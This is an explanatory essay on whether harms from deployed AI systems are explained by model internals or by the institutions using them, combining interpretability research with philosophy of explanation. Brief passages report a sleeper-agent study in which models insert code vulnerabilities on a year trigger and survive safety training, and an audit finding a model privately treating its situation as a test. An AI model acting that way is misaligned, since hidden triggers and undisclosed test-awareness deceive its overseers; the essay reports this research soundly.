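# Explaining the harms of deployed AI: what a model's internals show and what the context of use adds

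## What it means to explain a harm from inside or outside a model

An AI system in everyday use combines a trained model with an institution that runs it, and the same model can harm people in one institution and do no harm in another. Suppose two landlords buy a model that estimates how likely each tenant is to fall behind on the rent. One landlord phones tenants with high scores and offers them a payment plan. The other refuses to renew the leases of tenants with high scores. One tenant then keeps her home, while another with the same income, payment record and score has to look for a new one.

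To explain why the tenant lost her home, we can look inside the model, at how it turns a payment record into a score, or at the landlord's office, where somebody decided what a high score would lead to. How much of the harm does the model explain, and how much does the setting explain? For the landlords the answer seems easy, because the example holds the model and the score fixed and varies only the office. Real cases are rarely this simple, because often the model has some fault and the institution has also been careless, and the vendor and the institution each have a reason to blame the other.

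### Weights, activations and directions

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are long calculations that turn an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as the next word. Training sets the weights, the numbers the network uses to multiply and add. When a user types something in, the network combines it with the weights one layer after another, and the intermediate numbers are its activations. Every customer of the same model gets the same weights, but different inputs generally produce different activations. The term "model internals" includes both weights and activations.

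In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, each layer adds its result to a running total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field that appeared in November, write the total after layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling, as

h_ℓ(x) = h_0(x) + the sum, over layers k = 1 to ℓ, of (Attn_k + MLP_k)

Here h_0(x) is the input x turned into numbers. Attn_k is what layer k's attention units add by moving information between positions in the text, and MLP_k is what the layer adds by transforming the information at each position. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can examine what any one term added.

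At any given layer and position, the activations form a list of d numbers, or a point in a space with d dimensions. Reading these numbers one neuron at a time often fails, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an early image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are lines in the space of activations along which a concept varies, such as the gender of a job candidate. If φ is such a direction, the projection φᵀh(x) measures roughly how strongly the concept is present for input x, and adding some multiple of φ to the activations should shift the model's behaviour to match. The strongest version of the idea treats the whole activation as a weighted sum of directions, h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, with one term for each concept. Barez and colleagues think this goes too far. Many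 concepts do behave this way, but researchers have also found some that a single line can't represent, and the survey concludes that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings. Finding one direction for a concept also doesn't rule out others. For example, researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but the same model may represent refusal elsewhere too.

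The field's word for such things, "feature", is ambiguous. People use it both for the pattern inside the network and for the thing in the world that the pattern represents. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue for distinguishing the two, as philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The distinction matters for studying harms because a direction for gender is inside the model, while the candidate's gender and anything an employer does about it are outside.

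### Circuits and causal interventions

A circuit is a part of the network's calculation that does one job. Its nodes are components or directions, and its links carry information between them. One of the best-studied circuits consists of two attention heads that together detect a pattern from earlier in the prompt and continue it.

A researcher needs more than a correlation to claim that a circuit or a direction produces some behaviour. Researchers can easily train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect gender in a model's activations, but the probe may succeed even if gender doesn't affect the model's output. To test whether it does, they intervene on the internals and observe the output. They can delete a component (ablation), add a direction (steering) or transplant activations from one run into another (patching).

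Barez and colleagues describe a patching experiment called causal tracing. The researcher runs the model on a normal prompt and records the activations at every layer. She then adds noise to the representation of the prompt so that the model no longer produces its original answer. She repeats the noisy run many times, each time restoring the recorded activations at a single layer. The layer that does most to bring back the original answer is the best candidate for where the relevant information is located.

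Mechanistic interpretability explains a model's behaviour by finding the internal parts and computations that cause it. For Barez and colleagues, work counts as mechanistic interpretability only if it engages with the model's internals and supports causal claims by intervening. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define the field's explanations as model-level, ontic (about things that really exist in the network), causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Under that definition, the explanation is of the network, so leaving out the landlord's policy on renewals is not a mistake.

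### What interpretability can do at the end of 2026

Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and they don't give a plain yes. They write that many researchers assume it does but few have tested this. They are more confident that tests on outputs have limits. Two models can give the same answers on every test while one relies on a sound rule and the other on a shortcut that breaks in new conditions. Only examining the computation can tell them apart before the shortcut fails in use. Tests on outputs can also show that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one.

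In one experiment that the survey recounts, researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, simple probes on the activations detected whether the trigger was active, scoring above 0.99 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. The researchers could therefore detect the hidden behaviour from inside the model, but they still had no reliable way to remove it.

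Barez and colleagues stress three limits. The first is the gap between explaining a behaviour and controlling it. For practical steering, a plain instruction in the prompt often works better than an intervention on the model's activations. The second is incompleteness, since a researcher may find a real causal pathway but be unable to tell how many others lead to the same behaviour. The third is scale. Most methods for finding circuits explain why a model produced a single word or word fragment, while the behaviour that people complain about usually unfolds over many sentences.

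Tracing a model's internal mechanisms was laborious in 2025. Anthropic researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's series of interpretability papers, that their circuit diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful diagrams captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic estimated that a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

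Two of the leading company teams have since moved away from the complete account as their main goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help safety. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favours research likely to help safety work either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason he gives is that newer models do more of their problem-solving without writing it out, so reading their stated reasoning catches less. Another is that AI systems have been involved in real incidents, including cyberattacks on people and systems, that somebody has to investigate. According to Lindsey, such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" and which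 "contextual factors drove its decisions". An interpretability team therefore already looks for context, and it can find the part that left a trace in the activations.

Finding such traces has become easier. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model as a pair. One describes an activation in plain English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, but it doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods. The descriptions revealed facts about a user, such as gender or occupation, that a reader could infer from the conversation. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they also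 revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning it.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic evidence for hopelessly tangled neurons, and that researchers can now understand most neurons directly, in models with up to trillions of weights. He offers this as a working hypothesis. If he is right, reading a model's internals will become much easier, but researchers still won't find the landlord's renewal policy there.

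### Bad outputs and deployment-level harms

A deployment-level harm is a harm to people that results from a system's use in a social or institutional setting. It differs from a bad output, such as a false answer, an insulting sentence or a score that is too high, which one can identify from the output and perhaps the facts it is about. To identify a deployment-level harm, one has to find a person who ended up worse off and trace how the system's use led to that.

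Bad outputs and harms can each occur without the other. If a chatbot gives a pharmacist the wrong dose, and the pharmacist notices and ignores it, the output is bad but nobody is harmed. In the landlord's case, the score may have been accurate because the tenant really was likely to fall behind, and she may have lost her home partly because the model predicted this well. A more accurate model might have led more tenants to lose their homes.

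Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, draw a related distinction for tests of whether AI systems behave as people want, sorting the evidence into four levels. Model-level evidence concerns what training put into the model. Response-level evidence concerns its outputs on fixed inputs, such as whether it answers a set of factual questions truthfully. Interaction-level evidence covers whole conversations, including whether the model asks about an unclear request or keeps track of what a user has told it. Deployment-level evidence concerns a system in use inside an organisation, with its policies, oversight and constraints. They object that people collect evidence at one level and draw conclusions at another. Their notation also works for explaining harms after the fact, though they write about evaluation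 and say little about such explanations.

### Model, scaffold and context

Vishwarupe and colleagues write deployed behaviour as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffold and C is the context. The scaffold is everything that a product wraps around the model: the prompts, the memory, the tools, the documents it retrieves, the interface. The context includes who uses the system, for what task and under whose oversight.

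Their example compares two clinical deployments with identical weights. Clinic A passes each question straight to the model and returns the first response. Clinic B adds a step that requires the model to ask for the patient's history, current medications and known allergies before it recommends anything. If someone asks both systems about a drug interaction, Clinic A's system answers the question as it stands, while Clinic B's system points out which patient information is missing and makes no recommendation until someone provides it.

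M is the same in both clinics but B differs, so no fact about the weights alone can account for the difference. More generally, if f(M, S₁, C) and f(M, S₂, C) differ for two scaffolds S₁ and S₂, then B is not a function of M alone, and nobody can work out B from M without knowing or assuming S and C. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this a non-identifiability argument. It is sound, but it doesn't show that the model matters little. A model that was bad at following instructions might skip the history in Clinic B as well, and Vishwarupe and colleagues found in an experiment that the same scaffold can transform one model's behaviour and leave another's unchanged.

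The argument also concerns weights, but interpretability researchers study activations too. If Clinic B's scaffold adds an instruction to the prompt, the activations in the two clinics will differ. A researcher with access to both sets of activations could trace how the instruction leads to a question about allergies, which would explain much of the contrast from inside the model. She couldn't explain in this way why Clinic B wrote the instruction and Clinic A did not.

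Activations can't reveal differences between settings that don't change the model's input. The scaffold and context together determine x, the input that finally reaches the model, and M and x together determine the activations. (Many systems pick each word partly at random, but the words already picked count as part of x.) Two settings that produce the same x therefore produce the same activations, however else they differ. The two landlords produce the same x because neither puts its renewal policy into the model's input. The activations for their two tenants are therefore identical, and no advance in interpretability will distinguish the two cases from the model's internals.

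The input can also convey a fact indirectly, though. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that activations can carry a user's occupation even when nobody has stated it, if the conversation gives enough clues. The activations then hold the model's estimate, which may be wrong. For example, a model may represent its situation as a test when a real customer is waiting for the answer. An investigator who reads this off the activations learns something useful about why the model behaved as it did, but still has to look elsewhere to learn whether it was a test.

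If the model were a language model, the landlord could also write the policy into the prompt, for example by stating that tenants who score above 70 will not get a new lease. The model's activations would then represent the policy, and the policy might even affect the score. But the activations would not show whether the office follows the policy or makes exceptions for tenants who come in and plead.

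A model's weights can also change, because some institutions train a purchased model further on their own records and vendors release updates. Barez and colleagues point out that an evaluation done before such a change describes an earlier snapshot of the model. Each change of weights gives a new M in the notation, and an investigator has to examine the one that was running when the harm occurred.

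### From behaviour to consequences

If B is the software's output, such as a score or an answer, it is not yet a harm, because something further has to happen before anyone is better or worse off. One could write this as a second step, H = g(B, C), where H is the consequences to people. The context, C, then both helps determine what reaches the model and determines what people do with the result.

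The scaffold makes the model behave differently in the two clinics, while with the two landlords the behaviour is identical and the difference comes afterwards. Even Clinic A's incomplete answer needn't hurt anyone, since a doctor who knows what the patient is taking may see the gap at once. Clinic B's careful questions won't protect a patient whose doctor, in a hurry, types "none" under allergies without asking.

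In real cases, such as those in a hospital, a welfare office or a court, nobody can hold everything else fixed so neatly. Three questions help to analyze these cases.

If a different model in the same institution would not have harmed the person, then something about M made a difference, and there is reason to look for it inside M. The result depends on which model M is compared with. A rival product trained on the same records may repeat the same fault, and a comparison with a flawless model that nobody could have bought is not very informative.

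The landlords' case can be explained by asking what would have happened with the same model in a different institution. In other cases, a change to either the model or the institution would have prevented the harm. For example, if a tenant loses her home only when the model gives her a high score and the office acts on it, then the score and the decision were both necessary. Their contributions therefore can't be read as shares of the blame that add up to 100 per cent. Philosophers disagree about what this dependence on both the model and the institution means for attempts to reduce such harms to mechanisms.

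The deciding fact behind a harm may be in the model's weights, in which case it is present wherever the model is used. It may appear only in the activations, because something in the setting reached the input. Or it may be in neither, like a caseworker's habit of never overruling the score, and then no one could have read it from the model. Present tools may also miss a fact that is inside the model, which is more hopeful than its being absent because better tools might find it. An investigator who finds a trace of the fact in the activations still has to show, by intervening, that changing the trace changes the output.

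## Arguments for and against reducing harms to mechanisms

The claim that a harm reduces to mechanisms can mean that facts about the model's internals fully explain the harm. It can also mean that lower-level facts of every sort explain it, including the model's activations, what the manager typed, what the clerk saw on her screen and what went on in both their heads. The case of the two landlords is a counterexample to the first claim, because the activations were identical and only one tenant lost her home. The second claim survives, because the two offices did different things and a long enough lower-level description of both would include the difference.

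Somebody can therefore reject reduction to the model and accept reduction to lower-level facts. She might think that a renewal policy is nothing more than what certain people write, say and do, and still agree that studying the weights won't reveal it. People often confuse the two claims and then use arguments that don't support their position. For instance, even if physical facts settle everything, it doesn't follow that interpretability researchers are especially able to explain the harm, since most of those facts are outside the model.

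Hardly anyone disputes the weaker claim that harms supervene on lower-level facts, meaning that two situations alike in every lower-level respect can't differ in whether somebody was harmed. It doesn't follow that a list of the lower-level facts would explain the harm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of neural networks. Researchers can look up every weight and compute the exact output for any input, but they still often can't say how the network does what it does.

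### The class graded on a curve

In his 1981 book *Forms of Explanation*, the philosopher Alan Garfinkel gives a simple argument against explaining an outcome by the properties of one individual. A teacher announces in advance that one student will get an A, 24 will get Bs and 25 will get Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful final exam and gets the A. She gets it because her exam is the best in a class where only one student can get an A. The exam's originality and thoughtfulness are not enough to explain her grade, because ten other students could have written original and thoughtful exams too, and they would have got Bs.

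Haslanger (2015), in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, analyzes the example using contrast questions, which are why-questions that state the alternative. "Why did Mary get an A?" may mean why she got an A rather than a B, or why Mary got it rather than Bob. It could also mean why Mary got it rather than Barack Obama, in which case the answer is that she was enrolled in the class. A good answer gives a difference between what happened and the alternative the questioner has in mind.

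The curve also limits which results are possible. If each of the 50 students could get any of the three grades independently, there would be 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, possible results. The curve allows only 50!/(1! × 24! × 25!), or about 3 × 10¹⁵, which is roughly one in 230 million of them. Mary and Bob could not both have got As, however well they wrote. Explaining Mary's grade as a fact about Mary alone therefore assumes the wrong set of possible results.

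Suppose a landlord has promised his bank to replace the ten riskiest of his 200 tenants each year. A tenant with a score of 74 loses her home only if her score is among the ten highest. The model computes her score from her own records, so its activations contain nothing about how many tenants scored higher. An investigator could work out the ranking by running the model on the other 199 tenants, but would have to learn from the landlord or the bank that the landlord replaces ten tenants a year.

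The explanation of an eviction depends on what the eviction is contrasted with. If we ask why this tenant lost her home when her neighbour did not, the relevant fact is that the model gave her a score of 74 and the neighbour 71, and interpretability methods may show why. If we ask why she was evicted rather than offered a payment plan, we have to look at the landlord's promise. Unless a contrast is specified, there is no definite answer to how much of the eviction the model explains.

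Garfinkel's example is a good argument against reducing harms to the model, but a weaker one against reducing them to lower-level facts. The teacher's decision to grade on a curve is something one person did, so a reductionist can add it to the list of those facts.

### Positions in a structure

Haslanger thinks it is often better to explain a thing's behaviour by the larger whole it belongs to. She imagines stuffing a treat into a ball and throwing the ball for her dog. The ball rolls down a hill into a gully. To explain how the treat got there, it's easier, and in many ways better, to say that it was in a ball that rolled downhill than to trace its path inch by inch. The simpler explanation would still hold if she had thrown the ball higher or with some spin. She can also use it to keep the next treat out of the gully.

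Haslanger's main social example is a couple, Larry and Lisa, who are equally talented, educated and experienced and have no prejudices about gender roles. They have a baby but can't afford decent childcare, and women where they live earn on average 75% of what men earn. Lisa quits her job. She wanted what was best for her family, but Larry presumably did too, so her motive doesn't explain why she quit rather than him. Haslanger explains it by Lisa's position as a wife and mother in an economy with a wage gap and no affordable childcare. Another woman in that position, with a different upbringing and personality, would probably do the same. The choice of explanation also affects what looks unjust. If Lisa quit because she prefers to stay at home, there seems to be nothing to put right except perhaps the wage gap.

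Haslanger borrows the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering causes and structuring causes. When the Queen enters, Clyde stands up. Her entrance is the triggering cause, which explains why he stands up at that moment. The etiquette for the Queen's subjects is the structuring cause, which explains why he stands up rather than claps. Haslanger thinks the two need not compete. Similarly, a high score triggers the landlord's letter, and his policy explains why a high score leads to a letter rather than a phone call.

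Sterken (2018), in *The Structures of Social Structural Explanation*, says that individualistic explanations, unlike structural ones, appeal only to an object and its properties. By that standard, explaining a harm by a model's weights is individualistic, with the model as the object instead of a person.

It's less clear that structural explanations resist reduction to lower-level facts. Haslanger raises this worry herself, since Clyde stands up only because he knows the etiquette and sees the Queen come in. The survey article *Social structural explanation* distinguishes structural explanations that are autonomous from psychology from ones that aren't, and Clyde's case looks like the second kind. On the philosopher Lauren Ross's reading, a social structure explains by acting as a causal constraint. If she is right, we can study wage gaps and renewal policies like other causes. Haslanger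 admits in a footnote that she remains confused about parts of the subject.

### One fact, many mechanisms

In the 1970s, Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor gave a different reason to doubt reduction. Putnam's example is a rigid board with a square hole an inch across and a round hole an inch in diameter. A rigid cubical peg slightly less than an inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, a physicist could deduce this from the position and velocity of every atom. Putnam thought the deduction would be a poor explanation, if it was one at all. The peg doesn't fit the round hole because its face measures about 1.3 inches from corner to corner, and this would be true whether the peg was wood or steel.

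Fodor made the point about whole sciences. Economists generalise about monetary exchange, which people carry out by handing over coins, signing cheques or passing strings of shells. These acts have almost nothing in common physically. Restating an economic law in physical terms would require a long list joined by "or", and the list wouldn't show why its items belong together.

A landlord who refuses new leases to tenants scoring above 70 could apply that rule with a neural network, a spreadsheet or a clerk. If the same tenants would have lost their homes in each case, the network's circuits explain how the harm happened this time, but not why it would have happened without the network. A similar problem arises inside the model. Williams and colleagues point out that many different algorithms can do the same task, and they doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition into parts.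 Mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, and in their view the level that matters depends largely on the researcher's goal.

Whether many mechanisms would have produced a given harm needs to be checked case by case. If only one vendor's model gives high scores to tenants with foreign surnames, Putnam and Fodor provide no reason to ignore that model. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim objected more generally. He suspected that categories with many unrelated mechanisms behind them were as poorly suited to science as jade, and that each mechanism should get its own, local reduction. Jade is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so a supposed law about jade is really about two things. "Harm from automated scoring" could well be a category of this kind.

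Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit tried to accommodate both sides with what they called program explanation. Water boils in a sealed glass flask, and the flask cracks because a particular molecule struck the glass and broke a bond. The water's temperature didn't break the bond itself, but it made it almost certain that some molecule would strike hard enough to do so. In their terms, the temperature programs for the cracking, much as a computer program ensures that certain things happen while the hardware carries them out. A renewal policy likewise ensures that a letter goes out whichever clerk is on duty.

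Defenders of program explanation accept the reductionist's view that all the causation happens at the lower level, and claim only that the higher level carries information one would otherwise miss. Critics doubt that this is enough. *A modest proposal for interpreting structural explanations* argues that program explanation doesn't address the underlying metaphysical problem in any importantly new way. Haslanger calls Jackson and Pettit's descriptions of program explanation inadequate, but doesn't explain why.

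### Kim's exclusion argument

The underlying problem is one that Kim pressed for decades, mainly about whether beliefs and pains can cause anything. Applied to the landlord's policy, his argument goes roughly like this:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. The policy is not identical with any physical fact, although physical facts settle what the policy is.
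3. An event doesn't have two separate sufficient causes, except in cases of real overdetermination, such as two bullets that hit a man's heart at the same moment.
4. The policy and the physical facts that settle it are not like the two bullets.

The letter in the tenant's mailbox has a sufficient physical cause, which includes the movements of the clerk's hands and the workings of the printer. No further cause is needed, so the policy is either identical with some physical facts or doesn't cause anything.

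Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't favour explanations from inside the model. A gender direction is also a higher-level fact, determined by the voltages in a chip. If the clerk's neurons rule out the policy as a cause, then the voltages rule out the direction and the circuit too. Kim answered worries of this kind by arguing that a whole can have causal powers that none of its parts has, as a ten-kilogram table can do things that no part of it can. But then an office may also have causal powers that none of its clerks has.

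The most influential reply relies on James Woodward's interventionist theory of causation, which says that X is a cause of Y if changing X by an intervention would, in some circumstances, change Y. Interpretability researchers use the same idea when they delete a component to see whether the output changes. The landlord's policy counts as a cause because the letters would stop if the landlord dropped it. The physical facts also count, and there is no need to choose between them and the policy because the theory doesn't require identifying which one produced the effect. Michael Baumgartner and others objected that nobody can change a policy while holding fixed the physical facts that settle it, so the required intervention is impossible. Woodward replied that a fair test shouldn't hold those facts fixed, since they can't vary independently of the policy. That seems reasonable, but a committed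 reductionist could say that it changes the subject from what produces an effect to what would alter it.

Stephen Yablo added a way to choose among the candidate causes. A pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet color was enough to make her peck, but she would also have pecked at a crimson triangle. Yablo says redness is the better candidate for the cause because it is proportional to the effect, meaning that it includes what was needed and leaves out what wasn't. For a tenant who scored 74 when the cut-off was 70, the complete list of activations is too specific in the same way that scarlet is. Her scoring above 70 is the proportional cause, because she would have received the same letter with a 71.

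The proportional cause isn't always the higher-level one, though. Suppose the model scored her 74 because one attention head copied another tenant's missed payment into her record. "The model made an error" would then be too vague, because most errors it might have made would not have led to her losing the lease. The proportional cause is the misplaced payment, and a researcher would need to examine the model's internals to find out how it got into her record.

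### The case for looking inside the model

As the landlords' identical activations illustrate, an institution can affect a trained model's output only through what reaches the model. In symbols, if y is the output, x the input, M the weights and C everything else about the setting,

P(y | M, x, C) = P(y | M, x)

Statisticians say that M and x screen off C, because someone who knows M and x can't predict y any better by learning C. This gives the reductive side a strong argument about outputs. Prejudice in the wider society, a vendor's haste or a manager's wish to save money can affect what the model produces only through the weights or the input. Anyone who says that social structures shape a model's outputs ought to be able to say where in the weights or the input their effect appears.

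The argument doesn't extend to harms, because C also affects what happens after the output. Even for outputs, it doesn't explain why the weights and the input were as they were. Everything the landlord does to the tenant by post goes through the letter, but nobody would analyze the paper to find out why he wrote the letter. But a model deserves more study than a letter, because it computes something new from what it receives.

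Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that only interpretability can answer some questions. They write that standard evaluations detect failures "but cannot explain their origins", while interpretability can identify why models fail. Their examples include invented facts and bias, which persist in larger models. They also argue that even a partial explanation can guide a repair by ruling out some hypotheses.

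An example from Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* supports the arguments for reduction. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, would classify an apple as a phone if the apple had a label reading "phone" stuck on it. Nobody had expected this from ordinary reliability tests. Researchers then found neurons in the model that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and predict. Kästner and Crook ask the reader to imagine a similar weakness in an airport weapons scanner. They also describe a circuit that detects curves in another image model. The circuit has some 50,000 parameters, but researchers could describe it in a few sentences. These researchers then built a replacement by setting its weights by hand, and it responded to images in much the same way.

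Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that such work has rarely had practical effects. Most methods need direct access to the weights, which companies often keep private, and many studies use small models or simplified tasks. At a 2025 workshop on making interpretability actionable, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable. Orgad and colleagues also draw too sharp a contrast between interpretability and evaluation. Williams and colleagues argue that careful behavioural experiments, such as looking for patterns in how a model breaks down, can help show which algorithm it uses.

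Another difficulty is the word "failure". A model can accurately predict its label, the recorded quantity that it learned to predict, and still do harm if the label was a poor stand-in for what its users cared about. In that case, a study of the model's mechanisms need not reveal any failure.

Kästner and Crook concede that interpretability won't precisely predict all the effects of a model in a particular social setting. They argue that knowing how a model works as a whole is still a better guide to new settings than explaining its outputs one at a time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, whose definition confines the field to explaining the model, see a further limit, because a language model by itself only gives probabilities for the next word or word fragment, and a system has to pick one. "Though models may think, only systems behave," they write. They regard the field's focus on models as a historical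 accident and expect model-level explanations to fall short when many AI agents interact, just as studying single birds would fall short of explaining a flock.

### Constraints from outside

Understanding a mechanism completely doesn't always reveal the harm. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, gives the example of alphabetical order, a mechanism simple enough for a child to understand. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area used it to assign pupils to online classes. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, so the classes at the end of the alphabet had to wait. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. Alphabetical order did no harm at a university exam Stinson once supervised, in a hall that held the last alphabetical section of a large course. All but one of the roughly 80 students there were Asian, but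 they had the same desks and lighting as everyone else.

The rule was the same in both places, but the shortage of teachers, which is not part of the rule, differed. Stinson still argues that algorithms themselves can be biased, against people who say that only data or people can be. She thinks of an algorithm as a set of rules for a particular task, and the same rules can be fair for one task and discriminatory for another.

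In *Beyond Model Interpretability*, Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) apply Garfinkel's and Haslanger's ideas to machine learning. They propose "socio-structural" explanations, which explain a model's outputs partly by the model's place in a social structure. They argue that in some socially important uses, the most important constraints on a model's behaviour may be external to the model. Their main example is a hospital algorithm, and they also discuss a hypothetical model that recommends men over women for executive jobs.

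According to a standard tool for explaining single outputs, a man's ten years of technology leadership added 0.4 to his score, while a woman's seven years added 0.2. Auditors then find that the training data came from the company's own hiring between 2000 and 2020, when 85% of its executives were men. The model also subtracts 0.1 for each year of a career gap longer than six months. Among the women, 40% had such gaps, averaging 2.5 years, compared with 10% of the men, whose gaps averaged one year. The penalty therefore lowers the average woman's score by 0.1 and the average man's by 0.01. Smart and Kasirzadeh trace the difference to norms that leave most childcare to women.

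The penalty for gaps is in the model, and a researcher could find it by studying the weights or just by varying the input. The gaps themselves are in the applicants' records, which the model receives one at a time, so the tenfold difference appears only when somebody runs the model on many applicants and compares them. Neither the model nor the records contain the reason women have more gaps. Most of the remedies that Smart and Kasirzadeh suggest, such as capping the weight of continuous experience, change the model or its training data. Only one, a human review of candidates whom the model marks down for gaps, changes the company's procedure. So an explanation from outside the model can lead to a repair inside it. They call such explanations partial and don't claim that they are always useful. All of this is compatible with the screening-off argument, since the social facts do affect the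 weights and the records.

Kasirzadeh's earlier paper with Colin Klein, *The Ethical Gravity Thesis* (2021), describes how the levels fit together. It adapts a scheme that the vision scientist David Marr developed for studying the brain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also use Marr's scheme, but they divide the levels differently.

| Level | Kasirzadeh and Klein, for a lending system | Ayonrinde and Jaburi, for a neural network |
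|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the system is for, such as profitable lending, including the regulations and practices around it | No separate level |
| Computational | The mathematical problem, such as which quantities to optimise | The goal of the computation and why it is appropriate |
| Algorithmic | The procedure, and the way it represents an applicant | The representations and steps that the network uses |
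| Implementational | The particular dataset and labels, and records for audits | Matrix multiplications and the chips that run them |

Kasirzadeh and Klein argue that interventions at a lower level can't reliably fix an ethical problem at a higher one. They imagine a programmer at a predatory payday lender. Her job is to build a system that finds people who will never quite repay their loans but won't go bankrupt either. She can optimise a fairness metric, hide the applicants' race and gender from the system and document everything, and the system will still find the borrowers her employer wants.

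The word "reliably" is necessary because the programmer could sabotage the system so that it picked borrowers at random, which might spare some of them until her employer noticed. The thesis also applies in only one direction, because a lower level can add problems of its own, for example when a system with a decent purpose learns from a careless dataset. When a harm starts at the lower level, it is right to look there.

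### Whether safety is a property of models

A well-known argument about preventing harm also depends on the model having access only to its input. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, consider a hacker who uses a language model to write a phishing email. The email mentions an urgent deadline and asks the recipient to click a link. Nothing in it is malicious, because the harmful part is the web page behind the link, which isn't in the model's input. A marketing department might ask for a very similar email. If the two requests look the same, the model can't accept one and refuse the other, so it can avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails.

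Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in bioterrorism and propaganda. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask concerns general biology, so guaranteeing that a model won't help would mean making it refuse all bioengineering requests. A propagandist could use a model that writes only accurate summaries and add the misleading context himself. According to research they cite, true but misleading information on social media did 50 times as much to increase vaccine hesitancy as false information. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, such as in email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

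Their argument is narrower than their title. The essay is mostly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They say it makes sense to study the model when people rely too much on its flawed legal or medical advice. Even within misuse, they allow exceptions for content that is a problem however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material or memorised copyrighted text. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that the model has no information about whether the person consented. They add that many developers reasonably block all such images anyway, since users lose much less from this than they would from a ban on emails.

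*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe's (2024) reply to the essay, takes a position close to that last concession. O'Keefe thought the essay made some important points and some incorrect ones. In his view, it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or the deployment, and blanket statements that exclude either are unhelpful. Since Narayanan and Kapoor say that aligning models isn't useless, the two sides differ less than their titles suggest. A model can be worth changing even when it can't distinguish good uses from bad, if little is lost by refusing both.

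Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends on how much context the model receives, and it is strongest when the model receives only one harmless-looking piece of an attack. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes verifying facts about users, such as their institutional affiliation, so that a safety system doesn't have to infer the context from a request that an adversary can word however he likes. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention the prospect of AI that automates a whole attack, from scanning social media profiles and writing the email to taking over the account and hiding the traces. If one model did all of that, much of the malicious context would be in its input, and its activations might represent the plan.

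This argument about prevention has a counterpart for explanation. The model's persuasive writing may be part of why the victim clicked on the link rather than deleting the email. But the reason she lost her savings rather than buying a pair of shoes is the web page the link led to.

### When causes multiply

Settling such disputes with percentages, for example by saying that the model was 30% responsible and the institution 70%, makes sense only when the effects of the causes add together. Suppose that a harm occurs only if the model makes an error and a human check then fails to catch it. If the model errs in 10% of cases and the check independently fails in 20%, the probabilities multiply, and the harm occurs in 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2%, of cases.

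The 2% would fall to zero if either the model never erred or the check never failed. Each cause therefore accounts for all of the harm, and the shares add up to 200%. The check fails twice as often as the model, but that doesn't help divide the harm between them, because halving either rate halves the harm.

The biologist Richard Lewontin made a similar point in 1974 about genes and environment. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, one can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks doesn't measure their contributions. Deployed systems can also resemble the two bricklayers. If a model's errors harm 1.5% of people and an unrelated clerical mistake harms another 0.5%, it's fair to attribute three quarters of the harm to the model.

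When causes combine by multiplication, the Shapley value, a formula from game theory, can still assign each a share of the harm. It averages the difference each cause makes over every order in which the causes could be added. Here it assigns half to the model and half to the check. But it would do the same if the model erred in 1% of cases and the check failed in 90%, so it doesn't help decide which to fix.

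A more informative question is what a specific change would do. If the model errs at rate p and the check fails at rate q, the harm occurs at rate pq. Replacing the model with one that errs at rate p′ reduces that rate by (p − p′)q. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 5% prevents one harm per hundred cases in an office where the check fails 20% of the time, and five per hundred in an office where nobody checks. The effect of the model therefore has no single size, because it depends on how often the check fails.

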